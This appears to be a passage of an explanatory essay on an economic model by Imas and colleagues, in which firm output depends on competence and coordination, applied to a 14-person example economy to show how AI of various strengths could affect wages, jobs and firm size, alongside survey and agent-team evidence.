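The model divides ability into competence and coordination. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others, which includes understanding what they expect, passing on information accurately and working toward the same goal. A brilliant programmer whom nobody can work with has high competence but very little coordination. More competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size, while coordination determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows.

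To show how the two interact, Imas and colleagues build an economy of 14 people.

| Role | Number of people | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

Think of what they make as software that comes with a manual, so every firm needs both coding and writing. To find a firm's competence, average its members' scores in each skill and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages:

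competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing).

For a coder working alone, the harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, while an ordinary average would be 5. It stays close to the lower of the two scores, which makes sense if good code is worth little to customers who can't work out how to use it.

If three coders and three writers work in one firm, they average 5 in both coding and writing, so the firm's competence is 2 ÷ (1/5 + 1/5) = 5. Competence has nearly tripled, although nobody has become better at anything. The group calls this extra ability "mosaic intelligence" because the pieces are irregular and the gain comes from how they fit together.

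The size of that gain depends heavily on the use of the harmonic mean, which assumes that coding skill is a poor substitute for writing skill (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). With an elasticity of 1, a lone coder would score 3, and pairing up would raise competence by two-thirds. If the two skills were perfect substitutes, the lone coder would already score 5, and adding a writer would not raise the score. Imas and colleagues base the assumption on earlier work by Chad Jones on weak links in production and on Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The assumption seems about right for software or surgery, but less so for a small shop, where an assistant's charm can make up for being slow at the till.

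There is a little direct evidence. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026) reports that the group tested 100 people in six subjects and found that pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. In the model, random pairs of the 12 specialists would be mixed just over half the time, so deliberate pairing would raise average competence by about 41%. The two figures are surprisingly close given that the model is an invented example, though taking a quiz is quite different from running a firm.

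### Why doesn't one firm employ everyone?

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier, haggling and writing a contract. People form a firm when instructing an employee costs less than using the market. As *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises the argument, the firm stops growing when organising one more piece of work inside it costs as much as buying that work outside. Something must therefore make large firms costly to organise, or one firm would employ everyone.

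Imas and colleagues look for an explanation inside the firm. A bigger firm can divide work more finely, which raises output per worker, but each person has to coordinate with more colleagues. Two people building software side by side can both hold the whole design in their heads and fix mismatches immediately. If the team grows to 20, people spend more time in meetings, details get lost between subteams, and each subteam starts to care more about its own goals than about the product.

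They name three human limits behind this. Attention and memory are finite. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words, so the summary they give in a handover leaves things out. And people have their own careers, so what is good for a department head may be bad for the company, a problem that can get worse as the company grows. These limits set the "Coasean ceiling" on firm size. The name doesn't quite fit, since Coase compared the firm with the market, whereas the ceiling here comes entirely from friction inside the firm.

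For a firm with *m* workers and average coordination *c*, the example uses this formula:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^*c* × 1/(1+*m*).

The second term is the gain from dividing up the work. It is 2.4 for a person working alone and 4.5 for a firm of six, and it can never exceed 5.75, because eventually the work can't usefully be divided any further. The third term is what workers gain by building on what their colleagues have done. The last is their attention, which is spread over more people as the firm grows. The product of the last two terms falls with firm size if *c* is below 1.

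In a firm of six coders, dividing the work multiplies output by 4.48, and friction multiplies it by 0.61. With a competence of 1.8, each coder makes about 5.0 units, compared with 3.6 when working alone. In a firm of 12, each would make only 4.8. Twelve coders would produce 59.5 units as two firms of six and 57.2 as one firm, so competition splits them up.

### The best size for a firm

A firm should grow until the gain from dividing the work a little further no longer covers the added friction. At size *m*, adding a worker raises output per worker by a proportion of roughly 1.75/(1+*m*)² through the division of work and lowers it by roughly (1−*c*)/(1+*m*) through friction. The two are equal when 1+*m* is 1.75/(1−*c*), so the best size is

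*m*\* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so a firm of geniuses and a firm of novices have the same best size if they coordinate equally well, although the geniuses produce far more.

| Average coordination (*c*) | Best size | Output per worker at that size, for each unit of competence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 |
| 0.78 | about 7 | 2.93 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.91 |
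| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.94 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 |
| 1 | none | approaches 5.75 |

The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, and the average for all 14 people is 0.78. A firm staffed only by people like the coordinators, who have a coordination of 0.97, would do best with about 57 people.

When coordination is near 1, a small improvement greatly increases the best size of the firm. Going from 0.97 to 0.99 triples that size but raises output per worker by only 9%. At exactly 1, the benefit of building on colleagues' work cancels the loss from divided attention. Output per worker then keeps rising as the firm grows, approaching 5.75 times competence without reaching it, so there is no best size. Above 1, output per worker grows without limit, and one very large firm could undersell all others in a large enough market.

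Benchmarks could therefore miss the threshold. Imas and colleagues argue that an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any test could reorganise whole industries if the economy is already close to the threshold, and that even large gains in AI's skills could lead to little reorganisation if it is far away. On this view, the economy of 2026 is still far from the threshold.

The numbers are only illustrative. The paper calls the formula "a little 'ad hoc'", and its general results rest on broader assumptions about how output changes with size. Some companies have more than a million employees. For that to be the best size, the formula would need an average coordination above 0.999998, which seems too high given most people's experience of large companies.

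Large companies coordinate through hierarchies, so that most people deal with only a few others. Luis Garicano showed in 2000 how a hierarchy can save attention by routing problems to the people who can solve them. The model doesn't represent a company's structure separately, but includes its effects in a single score for each worker. If coordination depends partly on how a company arranges its workers, then a better way of managing AI agents could improve coordination without any improvement in the AI itself.

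### What the 14 people earn

In the example, the unit of money is the cost of running one copy of an AI. Buyers pay 0.3 for each unit of output and would buy far more than 14 people could make. A person who doesn't take a job in this market has an alternative worth 0.25. Firms compete for workers until they only break even, so they pay out everything they earn as wages.

| Arrangement | Output per worker | Coder's or writer's wage | Coordinator's wage |
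|---|---|---|---|
| Each coder alone | 3.6 | 1.09 | – |
| Six coders together | 5.0 | 1.49 | – |
| Three coders and three writers | 13.8 | 4.13 | – |
| Three coders, three writers and a coordinator | 13.0 | 4.15 | 2.41 |

Six coders in a firm each make 4.96 units and earn the 1.49 those units sell for, about six times their outside option. They can earn this much because buyers want more than they can produce and nobody can make another coder. When writers join, each coder's pay nearly triples to 4.13 without any improvement in coding.

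Each coordinator has a competence of 1, the lowest score of anyone tested alone, and would earn 0.70 working alone. Adding one to a team of six specialists still raises the team's output from 82.7 units to 91.0. Output per head falls slightly because the coordinator does little coding or writing, but the total rises by more than a coder could produce alone.

The paper's wage formula starts with the value of the goods that an average member of the seven-person firm produces, which is 3.90. It subtracts 77% of that for the coordinator's weak coding and writing and adds back 39% for good coordination, leaving 62%, or a wage of 2.41. Someone with equally weak coding and writing but only average coordination would be worth about 0.88 to the firm.

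The 39% is the coordinator's lead over the firm's average coordination (0.97 − 0.78) multiplied by the natural logarithm of one plus the firm's size. The same person is therefore worth more in a larger firm, where there are more people to coordinate. In this small economy, nearly all the benefit goes to the coordinators, since the specialists' wage rises only from 4.13 to 4.15. Still, an employer who hired on individual test scores would reject both coordinators, and the economy would make 165 units instead of 182.

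### Why a hundred copies are not a team

A hypothetical AI that scores 4 in both coding and writing, with the same coordination as the specialists (0.75), would have a competence of 4 when tested alone, more than twice that of any of the 14 people. Six copies working together would make 11.0 units each, while three coders and three writers, who each score 1.8 alone, would make 13.8 each.

Adding more copies of the AI doesn't close the gap, because they all have the same weak spots. On a graph of coding skill against writing skill, every copy sits on the same point, so their average does too. Human coders and writers sit far apart, and a firm can reach any point on the line between them by varying the mix. Imas and colleagues call all the points a group can reach this way its "capability envelope". They connect the idea to a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which showed that a varied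 group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individuals if the best share blind spots.

In the example, an AI that only matched the average person, with a competence of 1.69, would make under 5 units per copy. So AI can be well ahead of the average person and still fall some way short of a well-matched team. A firm also cares about what each copy costs to run, not just its output, and cheap AI can affect people's wages without replacing them.

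This advantage has a limit. With the same level of coordination, an AI that scored above 5 in both skills would outproduce the mixed team, even if it were far worse than the best coder at coding and the best writer at writing.

The argument also assumes that all the copies come from one model. The paper's definition of a capability envelope allows for teams of specialised AIs, but its formal model has a single type of machine. In practice, a company can build a varied team without people by buying one model for code and another for prose, or by adapting the same model in different ways. The advantage of human teams would then depend on how different the available models are. These models may share many weak spots if their makers train them on similar data, but the makers could change that.

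AI might eventually be much better than people at coordination, because the three human limits might not apply to it. Copies of one model could pass each other their complete working state, such as a whole codebase, rather than a summary, and they have no careers of their own to advance. According to the studies that Imas and colleagues collect, current AI agents are nowhere near this and often do badly in teams. The other half of their explanation is therefore that AI agents don't yet work together well enough to match a good human team by adding more copies.

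### Or have firms just been slow?

The model describes an economy that has finished adjusting, where every firm has the best mix of people and machines and no newcomer could profit by doing things differently. The real economy in 2026 is far from that point. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and they expect most of the transition in the labour market to come later. A simpler explanation for the small effect is that firms have not yet adjusted to AI.

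Survey estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, reports that about 18% of American firms used it at the end of 2025, based on Census Bureau data. Three central banks and an Australian university surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries at around the same time, and 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The surveys cover different countries and reach different firms. "Using AI" could also mean anything from automating a claims department to asking a chatbot to tidy up an email.

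Much of the use behind the 69% seems to have been closer to the email. About two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week, and over 80% had seen no measurable effect on their firm's employment or productivity in three years, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported (高雅, 2026, *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率*). A later survey of American executives, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), described adoption as "widespread but shallow". In November, executives were still telling Axios that most companies had bought AI tools for their staff without working out what to do next (Peck, 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*).

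According to the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet all had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years, and major technologies usually need more than ten. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. A firm first spends time and money retraining people and rearranging their work, so its productivity stalls or dips before it rises. ChatGPT was only three and a half years old in mid-2026, so a small effect is about what we would expect from earlier technologies. Daly (2026), president of the San Francisco Federal Reserve, made the same point in *The AI Moment*, saying that "transformations take time".

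One consultant in Yicai's article compared firms to a carriage driver who has just been given a car. A firm that adds AI to jobs it designed for people will work a little faster, but to gain more, it has to decide again who does what. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum said that large companies find this hardest, partly because some of the managers who would have to approve the changes have a stake in the old arrangement. She said that small start-ups find it much easier.

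Like the Google DeepMind group's explanation, this one places the problem in organisations and implies that AI's test scores are a poor guide to its economic effect. But the two lead to different predictions. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, the effects should keep growing for years even if AI never improves again. If the obstacle is AI's poor coordination, most industries would still be made up of many firms employing people even after firms had thoroughly adopted today's AI. The best evidence would come from firms that have already reorganised around AI, since they have overcome slow adoption but not AI's poor coordination.

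Judging by the timing, slow adoption is probably the larger reason capable AI has changed the economy so little so far.

 An executive who uses AI for 90 minutes a week has not yet run into the limits of its teamwork.

### Gains that the statistics miss

Some of AI's economic effect may be missing from the figures. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported that AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The measurements may not capture all of the gains, or the executives may be overestimating them.

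The statistics may be missing some of the gains, because these seemed to come mainly through innovation and demand, and less through cutting costs. Statisticians find it much harder to value a better product than to count a firm that makes the same product with fewer people. If an accountant uses AI to answer clients the same day instead of the following week and charges the same fee, the clients are better off, but recorded output may not change. The J-curve adds to the problem, because the hours staff spend redesigning their work are an investment in later output, but the accounts mostly treat them as an ordinary cost.

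Poor measurement can't explain everything, though. The overall effect on jobs also looks small, and jobs are much easier to measure than the value of a faster answer from an accountant.

### Checking the work, and wanting it

Another possibility is that people can't check AI's work as fast as AI produces it. The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu make this argument, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. If a lawyer spends three hours drafting a contract and one hour checking it, an AI that drafts instantly can at most quadruple the lawyer's output, however capable it is. If the lawyer needs three hours to check a draft they didn't write, output rises by only a third.

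The harmonic mean has the same property. If a firm scores 5 in both coding and writing and AI makes its coding infinitely good, its competence only doubles, from 5 to 10, because its writing still scores 5. If checking is one of the skills a firm needs, then Catalini, Hui and Wu have found a weak link of the kind that Imas and colleagues build into their model. In that case, AI could have a large effect on the economy by getting better at checking, even if it remained bad at teamwork.

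All of these explanations concern how much firms can produce. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Diane Coyle complains that nearly all economic studies of AI share this focus and few ask what the extra productivity would be for. Growth comes from meeting people's needs and wants, so a technology that makes reports and presentations faster will add little if nobody wanted more of them. The 14-person economy can't show the effect of limited demand, because its buyers will take whatever amount the workers can make, at a price of 0.3.

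## What happens to wages, jobs and firms as AI improves?

Imas and colleagues next make the 14 people compete with AI by letting firms rent any number of AI copies for 1 each. They also add a small niche market alongside the existing large market, where buyers pay 0.3 per unit. Niche buyers pay less as output grows and would not take more than 200 units even for free. Without AI, nobody serves the niche, because people can sell everything they make for 0.3 in the large market.

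They then consider four kinds of AI. Minimal AGI at least matches the average person in skill and coordination, but its skills don't exceed the best human's and its coordination is below 1. Supercompetent AI is better than every human at every task, but its coordination is at most 1. Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1, so each copy produces more as the firm grows, but its skills stay within the human range. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is better than every human at every task and at coordination, and its coordination is above 1.

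| AI available | AI skill | AI coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | Specialists in work | Coordinators in work | Firms in the large market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 12 | 2 | 7 people |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 12 | 2 | about 7 members |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 12 | 2 | about 7 members |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 | 0.97 | one giant AI firm |
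| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 | 0 | one giant AI firm |

The rows are examples with chosen numbers, not successive stages of AI development. The minimal AGI is the weakest AI that qualifies as AGI, and the ASI coordinates less well than the supercooperative AI. Imas and colleagues solved each case numerically. They searched for a new firm that could enter at a profit and found only negligible gains, but they did not prove that a growing market would converge to these figures. The model allows fractions of people and firms, so employment can be 0.97 of a coordinator.

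### Lower pay, same jobs

With minimal AGI, all 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls by 30% and coordinators' by 46% because the price of what they make falls. A firm of seven AI copies makes 4.95 units per copy, and each copy costs 1, so a unit costs about 0.20. If buyers still paid 0.30, the firm would take in nearly 50% more than its costs, so new firms would keep renting copies to produce more until the price fell to 0.20. The 14 people could never have produced enough to lower the price in the large market this way.

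Human teams are still far more productive than AI firms, at nearly 14 units per specialist, but they now sell each unit for a third less. Specialists would earn about 2.8 in their old teams, but they get slightly more because some of them can join AI firms. A coder scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing, an average of 5, which is nearly three times the AI's 1.69 in each skill. A simple average works because the AI copies supply both skills evenly, so a little more of either is equally useful. The coder's slightly worse coordination reduces this advantage by 0.07, so a coder is worth 2.90 copies and earns 2.90.

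Coordinators lose more because specialists can now work alongside AI instead. A coordinator would be worth only 0.99 to an AI firm, so both coordinators stay in a human team with about five specialists. The team sells its output for 17.5. It has to pay each specialist the 2.90 they could earn alongside AI, which leaves 2.6 for the two coordinators to share.

### When AI is better at every task

Supercompetent AI makes 35 units per copy, and the price falls to just under 0.03. Specialists' pay falls almost as steeply, to 0.39. The specialists work in two six-person teams in the niche, where pay is slightly better than in the large market because AI firms can't operate at their best size there. A firm of that size, with seven copies, would make 247 units, more than the niche's buyers would accept.

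Coordinators join AI firms and earn more than specialists. The wage formula is the same as before, but it now compares a worker with an AI copy. It starts with the cost of a copy, which is 1, subtracts 0.92 because a coordinator has a twelfth of the AI's skill, and adds 0.39 for better coordination, which leaves 0.48. If AI became still more skilled, the 0.92 would rise towards 1, but the 0.39 would stay the same, because good coordination raises a firm's output by the same percentage however skilled the copies are. Specialists lack this protection, and by the same arithmetic they would do better to stop working once AI's skill reached about 20.

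Even so, the coordinators have lost 80% of their original pay. Imas and colleagues give another example, with ten units of skilled workers who coordinate badly and one unit of coordinators. As AI's skill rises from 4 to 12, the skilled workers lose their jobs. The coordinators stay on in firms that are about 99% AI, but their wage falls from 1.62 to 1.01, barely above the 1 they could earn elsewhere.

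These falls may be less severe than they look because the model measures wages in multiples of the cost of an AI copy. A specialist's wage of 4.15 used to buy 13.8 units of output. With supercompetent AI, the wage falls to 0.39 but still buys 13.8 units, and a coordinator's wage buys about twice as many units as before. The model can't be used to determine whether people are poorer, because that depends on how the prices of food, housing and everything else move relative to the price of computing, and the model has only one product.

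Buyers gain from the lower prices. Imas and colleagues prove that better AI never reduces total surplus, the output's value to buyers minus the cost of the labor and computing used to make it. But nobody in the model profits from owning AI, since firms break even and computing sells at cost. The model is therefore a poor guide to how income would be split between workers and owners, which Imas and Trammell disagreed about.

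### One firm for the whole market

Supercooperative AI takes over the large market with a skill of only 1.69, far below that of the best coder or writer. No human team can compete there, because an AI firm's unit cost falls towards zero as it adds copies of the AI.

This concentration follows from a theorem and doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. If the AI is below the coordination threshold, each firm's share of output shrinks towards zero as the market grows, because the industry expands by adding more firms of limited size. If the AI is above the threshold, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration, approaches 1, the value it has when one firm makes everything. The theorem does not cover an AI exactly at the threshold.

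One firm takes the whole market because it can produce at a lower cost than several firms could. For an AI with coordination *c* above 1, the cost of making a large quantity *Q* in one firm is roughly proportional to *Q*^(1/*c*). With coordination of 1.6, doubling output raises the cost by only 54%, so splitting production equally between two firms would make it 30% more expensive. With coordination of 1.05, splitting adds only about 3%. The change at the threshold is abrupt because any cost advantage wins the whole market in the model, whereas in reality many buyers would pay 3% more to have a second supplier.

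Imas and colleagues also doubt that a single firm would take over in practice. They list regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts as likely obstacles. The giant firm in their model charges only enough to cover its costs, because otherwise an outsider could offer everyone a better deal and replace the whole industry. A real company with no rivals might be much harder to replace and could raise its prices.

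All 12 specialists find work in the niche, but about one of the two coordinators doesn't. The other works in a human team because, at a wage of 0.25, a person is a cheaper coordinator than an AI copy. There aren't enough specialists for human teams to supply the whole niche, so a mixed firm supplies the rest, with AI as the coordinator. The coordinator who loses the job is no worse off than the one who keeps it, because a coordinator also gets 0.25 outside this market.

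### At the threshold of superintelligence

ASI is better than any of the 14 people at everything, but all 12 specialists have jobs because of comparative advantage: a less productive worker can still be worth hiring at a low enough wage. In the niche, an AI firm could make everything buyers want with fewer than four copies, each making about 51 units. A specialist in a six-person team makes 13.8 units, or 27% as many, so the team can compete if its members accept a wage of 27% of what a copy costs. They accept it because their alternative is worth only 0.25. The cost of the computing that could replace the workers sets their wage, as in Restrepo's (2025) model.

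The large market employs no people, since the price there falls towards zero. In the niche, the price stays above zero because an AI firm runs out of customers before it can grow large.

If the niche's price fell by another 7%, the specialists would earn less than 0.25 and stop working. Imas and colleagues warn that this scenario applies only around the threshold of ASI, and they do not consider what would happen to jobs if ASI improved further. The scenario therefore gives no reason to expect people to keep their jobs alongside much stronger AI.

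### Gradual and sudden job losses

Specialists keep their jobs in all four cases partly because their outside option is so poor. To show how specialists could lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option from 0.25 to 1, the cost of an AI copy. Someone who can get 1 elsewhere won't work for less, so firms will employ only people who are worth at least as much as a copy. Coordinators are out of work throughout both examples that follow.

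In the example of gradual loss, AI has a coordination of 0.96 and its skill rises from 3 to 3.4. At first, one firm in the niche employs 4.58 specialists alongside about 6.4 AI copies. It employs 2.39 specialists when AI skill reaches 3.15, and none at about 3.3. A balanced pair of specialists is still more skilled than two copies at that point (an average of 5 against 3.3), which would make each specialist worth 52% more than a copy, but their worse coordination cancels that advantage.

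In this example, a 10% improvement in AI's skill removes every remaining job, so the change is faster than "gradual" suggests. The example also begins after AI has replaced the human-only firms in the niche, when more than seven of the 12 specialists are already out of work.

In the example of sudden job loss, AI has a skill of 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80. All 12 specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. At that level, AI firms of 11 copies make 13.8 units per copy, the same as each specialist makes in a six-person human team. If AI gets slightly better, human teams can't compete while paying each member 1, so all 12 specialists lose their jobs.

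With the original outside option of 0.25, those specialists would have kept their jobs at lower pay, which would have stayed at about 0.60 or more as AI's coordination approached 1. In both examples, the AI that replaces the last worker still counts as minimal AGI. So minimal AGI can cut pay without eliminating any jobs, as in the table, or put everyone out of work, depending on how strong it is within that range and what else people could do.

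### Why the losses can be sudden

The difference comes from whether people and AI produce more in the same firm or in separate ones. Let λ be the share of a firm's members who are human, and let *a*(λ) be the most output per member that a firm with that mix can achieve at its best size. An all-human firm makes *a*(1) and an all-AI firm makes *a*(0). If the graph of *a* bows upwards, then for every mix in between,

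*a*(λ) > λ × *a*(1) + (1 − λ) × *a*(0).

A mixed firm then makes more than the same people and copies would make in separate firms, and firms gradually change the mix as AI improves. If the graph sags instead, a mixed firm makes less than separate firms would, so it can't survive. Human firms then compete directly with AI firms, and the human firms all become unprofitable at the same point.

Complementary skills make the graph bow upwards. Suppose people score 2 in coding and 1 in writing, AI scores 1 in coding and 2 in writing, and both coordinate equally well. A firm of only people or only AI has a competence of 1.33, and a half-and-half firm has 1.5, so mixing raises output per member by 12.5%.

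When people and AI differ in coordination, a mixed firm makes less per member than the average of an all-human firm and an all-AI firm. If their skills are the same but people have a coordination of 0.8 and AI has 0.4, then with the settings Imas and colleagues use here, all-human firms make 1.61 units per member and all-AI firms make 1.10, an average of 1.36. A half-and-half firm makes 1.26. Good coordinators are most valuable in large firms, but adding poor coordinators to a firm lowers the size at which it works best.

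Imas and colleagues prove both cases for an economy with one type of person, provided that firms can find enough workers and customers to reach their best size. In practice, gradual and sudden job losses may differ less than they do in the theorem. At the point where the 12 specialists lose their jobs, the graph sags only slightly, as a half-human firm would make 13.77 units per member, against 13.78 for an all-human or all-AI firm. If the graph bowed upwards by the same small amount, the losses would count as gradual but happen almost as fast. The graph can also change from bowing upwards to sagging as AI's coordination improves, and unemployment would then rise slowly for a while before jumping.

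The model leaves out the time firms need to adjust, so it doesn't predict how long the losses would take. "Sudden" here means that a small improvement in AI eventually removes many jobs. A human firm that can no longer compete might still survive for years on loyal customers or long contracts.

Imas concluded that AI's impact "will likely show up in wages before market structure or employment". The example of sudden loss fits this, since specialists' pay falls from 1.14 to 1 while all of them still have jobs. The example of gradual loss doesn't, because the specialists already earn only what they could get elsewhere, so their pay can't fall further as jobs disappear. Falling wages are therefore a useful warning only in occupations that pay more than workers could get elsewhere.

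### Technology and reorganisation

AI changes what a worker is worth to a firm as it stands, and it also changes the firm. Imas and colleagues split the change in a worker's wage accordingly:

change in wage = technology effect + reorganisation effect.

The technology effect is the change that would occur if the firm kept the same people and the same number of AI copies. The reorganisation effect comes from changes in the firm's size, its share of AI and its mix of people. The split is a theorem that follows directly from the chain rule of calculus, and it doesn't determine the sign or size of either effect. It applies to firms that employ both people and AI and change smoothly.

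The coordinators in the 14-person economy show roughly how much reorganisation can matter. In the old seven-person teams, each coordinator added 8.0 units of output, worth 2.41 at the original price. When supercompetent AI pushes the price down to 0.028, those units are worth 0.23, less than a coordinator's outside option. If the old teams had been the only employers, both coordinators would have stopped working. Instead, they earn 0.48 because they can move to firms full of AI copies that need coordinating.

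Imas and colleagues also give an example in which reorganisation turns a pay cut into a temporary rise. As AI improves, firms grow, and coordinators' wages rise at first because good coordination is worth more in a larger firm. Wages fall later as AI catches up. If firms couldn't reorganise, wages would fall from the start. But the human coordinators in this example have a coordination level of 1.5, far above the threshold of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that human limits hold firms back. The calculation also covers only 21 points and a limited set of possible firms, so it shows that such a reversal is possible but not that it is likely.

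Reorganisation can also hurt workers. In another example, people are slightly more skilled than AI and work in tiny firms that supply a negligible part of a very large market. They earn about 1.08 while AI's coordination is just below 1. Once coordination passes 1, one AI firm undercuts the human firms and the wage drops to the outside option of 1. The tiny firms had been supporting everyone's pay, even though their share of output made them look unimportant. Imas and colleagues prove this drop in the limit as the market grows, but they don't show that wages would fall so suddenly in a market of ordinary size.

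### Why firms can shrink, grow and shrink again

In the model, a firm's size is the number of people plus AI copies. More skilful AI doesn't change the best size for a given mix of members, but it can make firms smaller by changing the mix. Suppose a team has an average coordination of 0.90, so its best size is 16 or 17. If AI becomes skilful enough for the firm to replace half the team with copies that have a coordination of 0.75, the average falls to 0.825 and the best size to 9.

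Better AI coordination raises the best firm size, and the resulting change in the mix of AI and people can strengthen or weaken this effect. If AI already coordinates better than people, a growing firm has more use for good coordination, so it takes on a larger share of AI. That raises average coordination, so the firm grows further. If people still coordinate better, more AI lowers the average and slows the growth. Imas and colleagues prove this for the type of formula used in the example, assuming one type of person and some workers to spare.

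Once coordination passes 1, a firm can grow until it supplies its whole market. After that, better coordination makes it smaller, because it needs fewer copies to supply the same buyers. For example, if AI has a skill of 1.69 and buyers want a million units, a firm with coordination of 1.05, just above the threshold, would need about 59,000 copies to supply them all. With coordination of 1.6, it would need about 1,400, or about 2% as many. Unless lower prices bring in many more customers, the largest firms would exist only around the time AI crosses the threshold.

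### What coordination adds to a list of tasks

In economic models that treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each task goes to whichever person or machine can do it more cheaply. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed an influential version in 2018. Suppose there are 100 tasks and a person's productivity is 100 at each of them, while AI's is 200 at half the tasks and 10 at the rest. Firms will give AI the half it does well and people the rest, as long as a worker costs between half as much and ten times as much as a copy of the AI.

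In a model like this, wages first rise and then fall as AI learns more tasks. They rise because cheaper automated work makes the remaining human work more valuable, and fall later because people have to compete for the few tasks that are left.

Imas and colleagues prove that the task model is a special case of their own model. If doubling a firm's members always doubles its output, and the firm assigns tasks in the best way, the two models give the same output and division of tasks. They also give the same wages once any machines are in use. Firm size then makes no difference, since merging or splitting firms changes nothing.

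When size does matter, coordination can keep people in work after AI has overtaken them at every task. With one type of person, and under the conditions that make job losses gradual, people are out of work when

best relative skill + coordination lead × ln(1 + *m*) ≤ outside option ÷ cost of a copy.

A person's best relative skill is their productivity divided by AI's, at the task where that ratio is highest. Their coordination lead is their coordination minus AI's, and *m* is the best size of an all-AI firm.

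In one of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as a person at every task, so the best relative skill is 0.5. The outside option is 0.6 and a copy costs 1. If only task skill mattered, nobody would work, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. But people have a coordination of 0.95, and while AI's is 0.80, their lead adds 0.14, for a total of 0.64, which keeps them employed. Once AI's coordination reaches about 0.88, they are all out of work, even though AI has not improved at any task.

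## How far does the evidence support the model?

Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. They also argue that the model fits what has happened so far, citing research on teams of AI agents and on jobs and pay. The research on teams matters most because poor coordination is half of their explanation for AI's small economic effect.

### How much does another agent add?

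In September 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how the output of a team of AI agents grows with its size. As Imas and colleagues report it, output is proportional to

(number of agents)^γ, with γ between 0.48 and 0.68.

Doubling a team therefore multiplies its output by 1.39 to 1.60 (2^0.48 to 2^0.68). If 10 agents write 100 software tests in an hour, 20 agents write 139 to 160, so each agent writes 20–30% fewer, and this drop gets larger as the team grows.

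| Number of agents multiplied by | Output multiplied by, if γ = 0.48 | If γ = 0.68 | If γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 9 | 23 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 110 | 1,000 |

In the model, one giant AI firm takes over a large market only if γ exceeds 1, and Ord's range is far below that. This is decent evidence that today's AI can't run such a firm, but weaker evidence that AI coordinates worse than people do. The average person in the 14-person economy has a coordination of 0.78, but that figure is invented. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, notes that economists have long seen similar losses, called "stepping on toes", in human groups. He thinks AI swarms behave much like human teams. If so, people's advantage over AI has to come from combining different skills.

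Ord also measured work in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, rather than in output. In the passages that Clark quotes, a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to do equally well, and multiplying the number of agents by ten achieved as much as giving one agent three to five times the tokens. The exponent therefore shows how much longer one agent would have to work to match a larger team. That equals the gain in output only if an agent that works twice as long produces twice as much, which is unlikely on hard problems. If doubling the tokens raised one agent's output by only 20%, doubling the team would raise output by 9–13%.

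The estimate is hard to reconcile with the formula in the 14-person example. With a coordination of 0.5, four copies in that formula make 4.3 times as much as one copy, because small teams gain a lot from dividing up the work. Ord's four agents did only as much as one agent could with twice the tokens. The model's coordination score describes how output grows in very large teams, so a test on four agents may be a poor measure of it. Or AI agents may gain almost nothing from dividing up work, in which case the formula overestimates their output.

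On the other hand, Imas and colleagues think Ord's figures probably understate the economic value of AI teams because the figures leave out speed. Ord's four agents each used half as many tokens as the single agent and ran at the same time, so they could in theory finish in half the time. Suppose an online shop's checkout breaks and the shop loses £5,000 an hour. If one agent would take four hours to fix it and four agents would take two, the team saves the shop £10,000, so doubling the computing would hardly matter to the shop. The model doesn't include time, so it can't account for this benefit.

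Ord himself had hoped for a lower number, since teams this effective could speed up AI research.

### Do agent teams fail because they can't cooperate?

Most studies of failing agent teams are old for this field. In March 2025, Cemri and colleagues reported that AI teams failed on 41–87% of benchmark tasks. Imas and colleagues attribute the failures to agents working at cross purposes, losing information at handovers and not checking results properly. But a failure rate alone can't show that teamwork was the problem, since a single agent might have failed as often.

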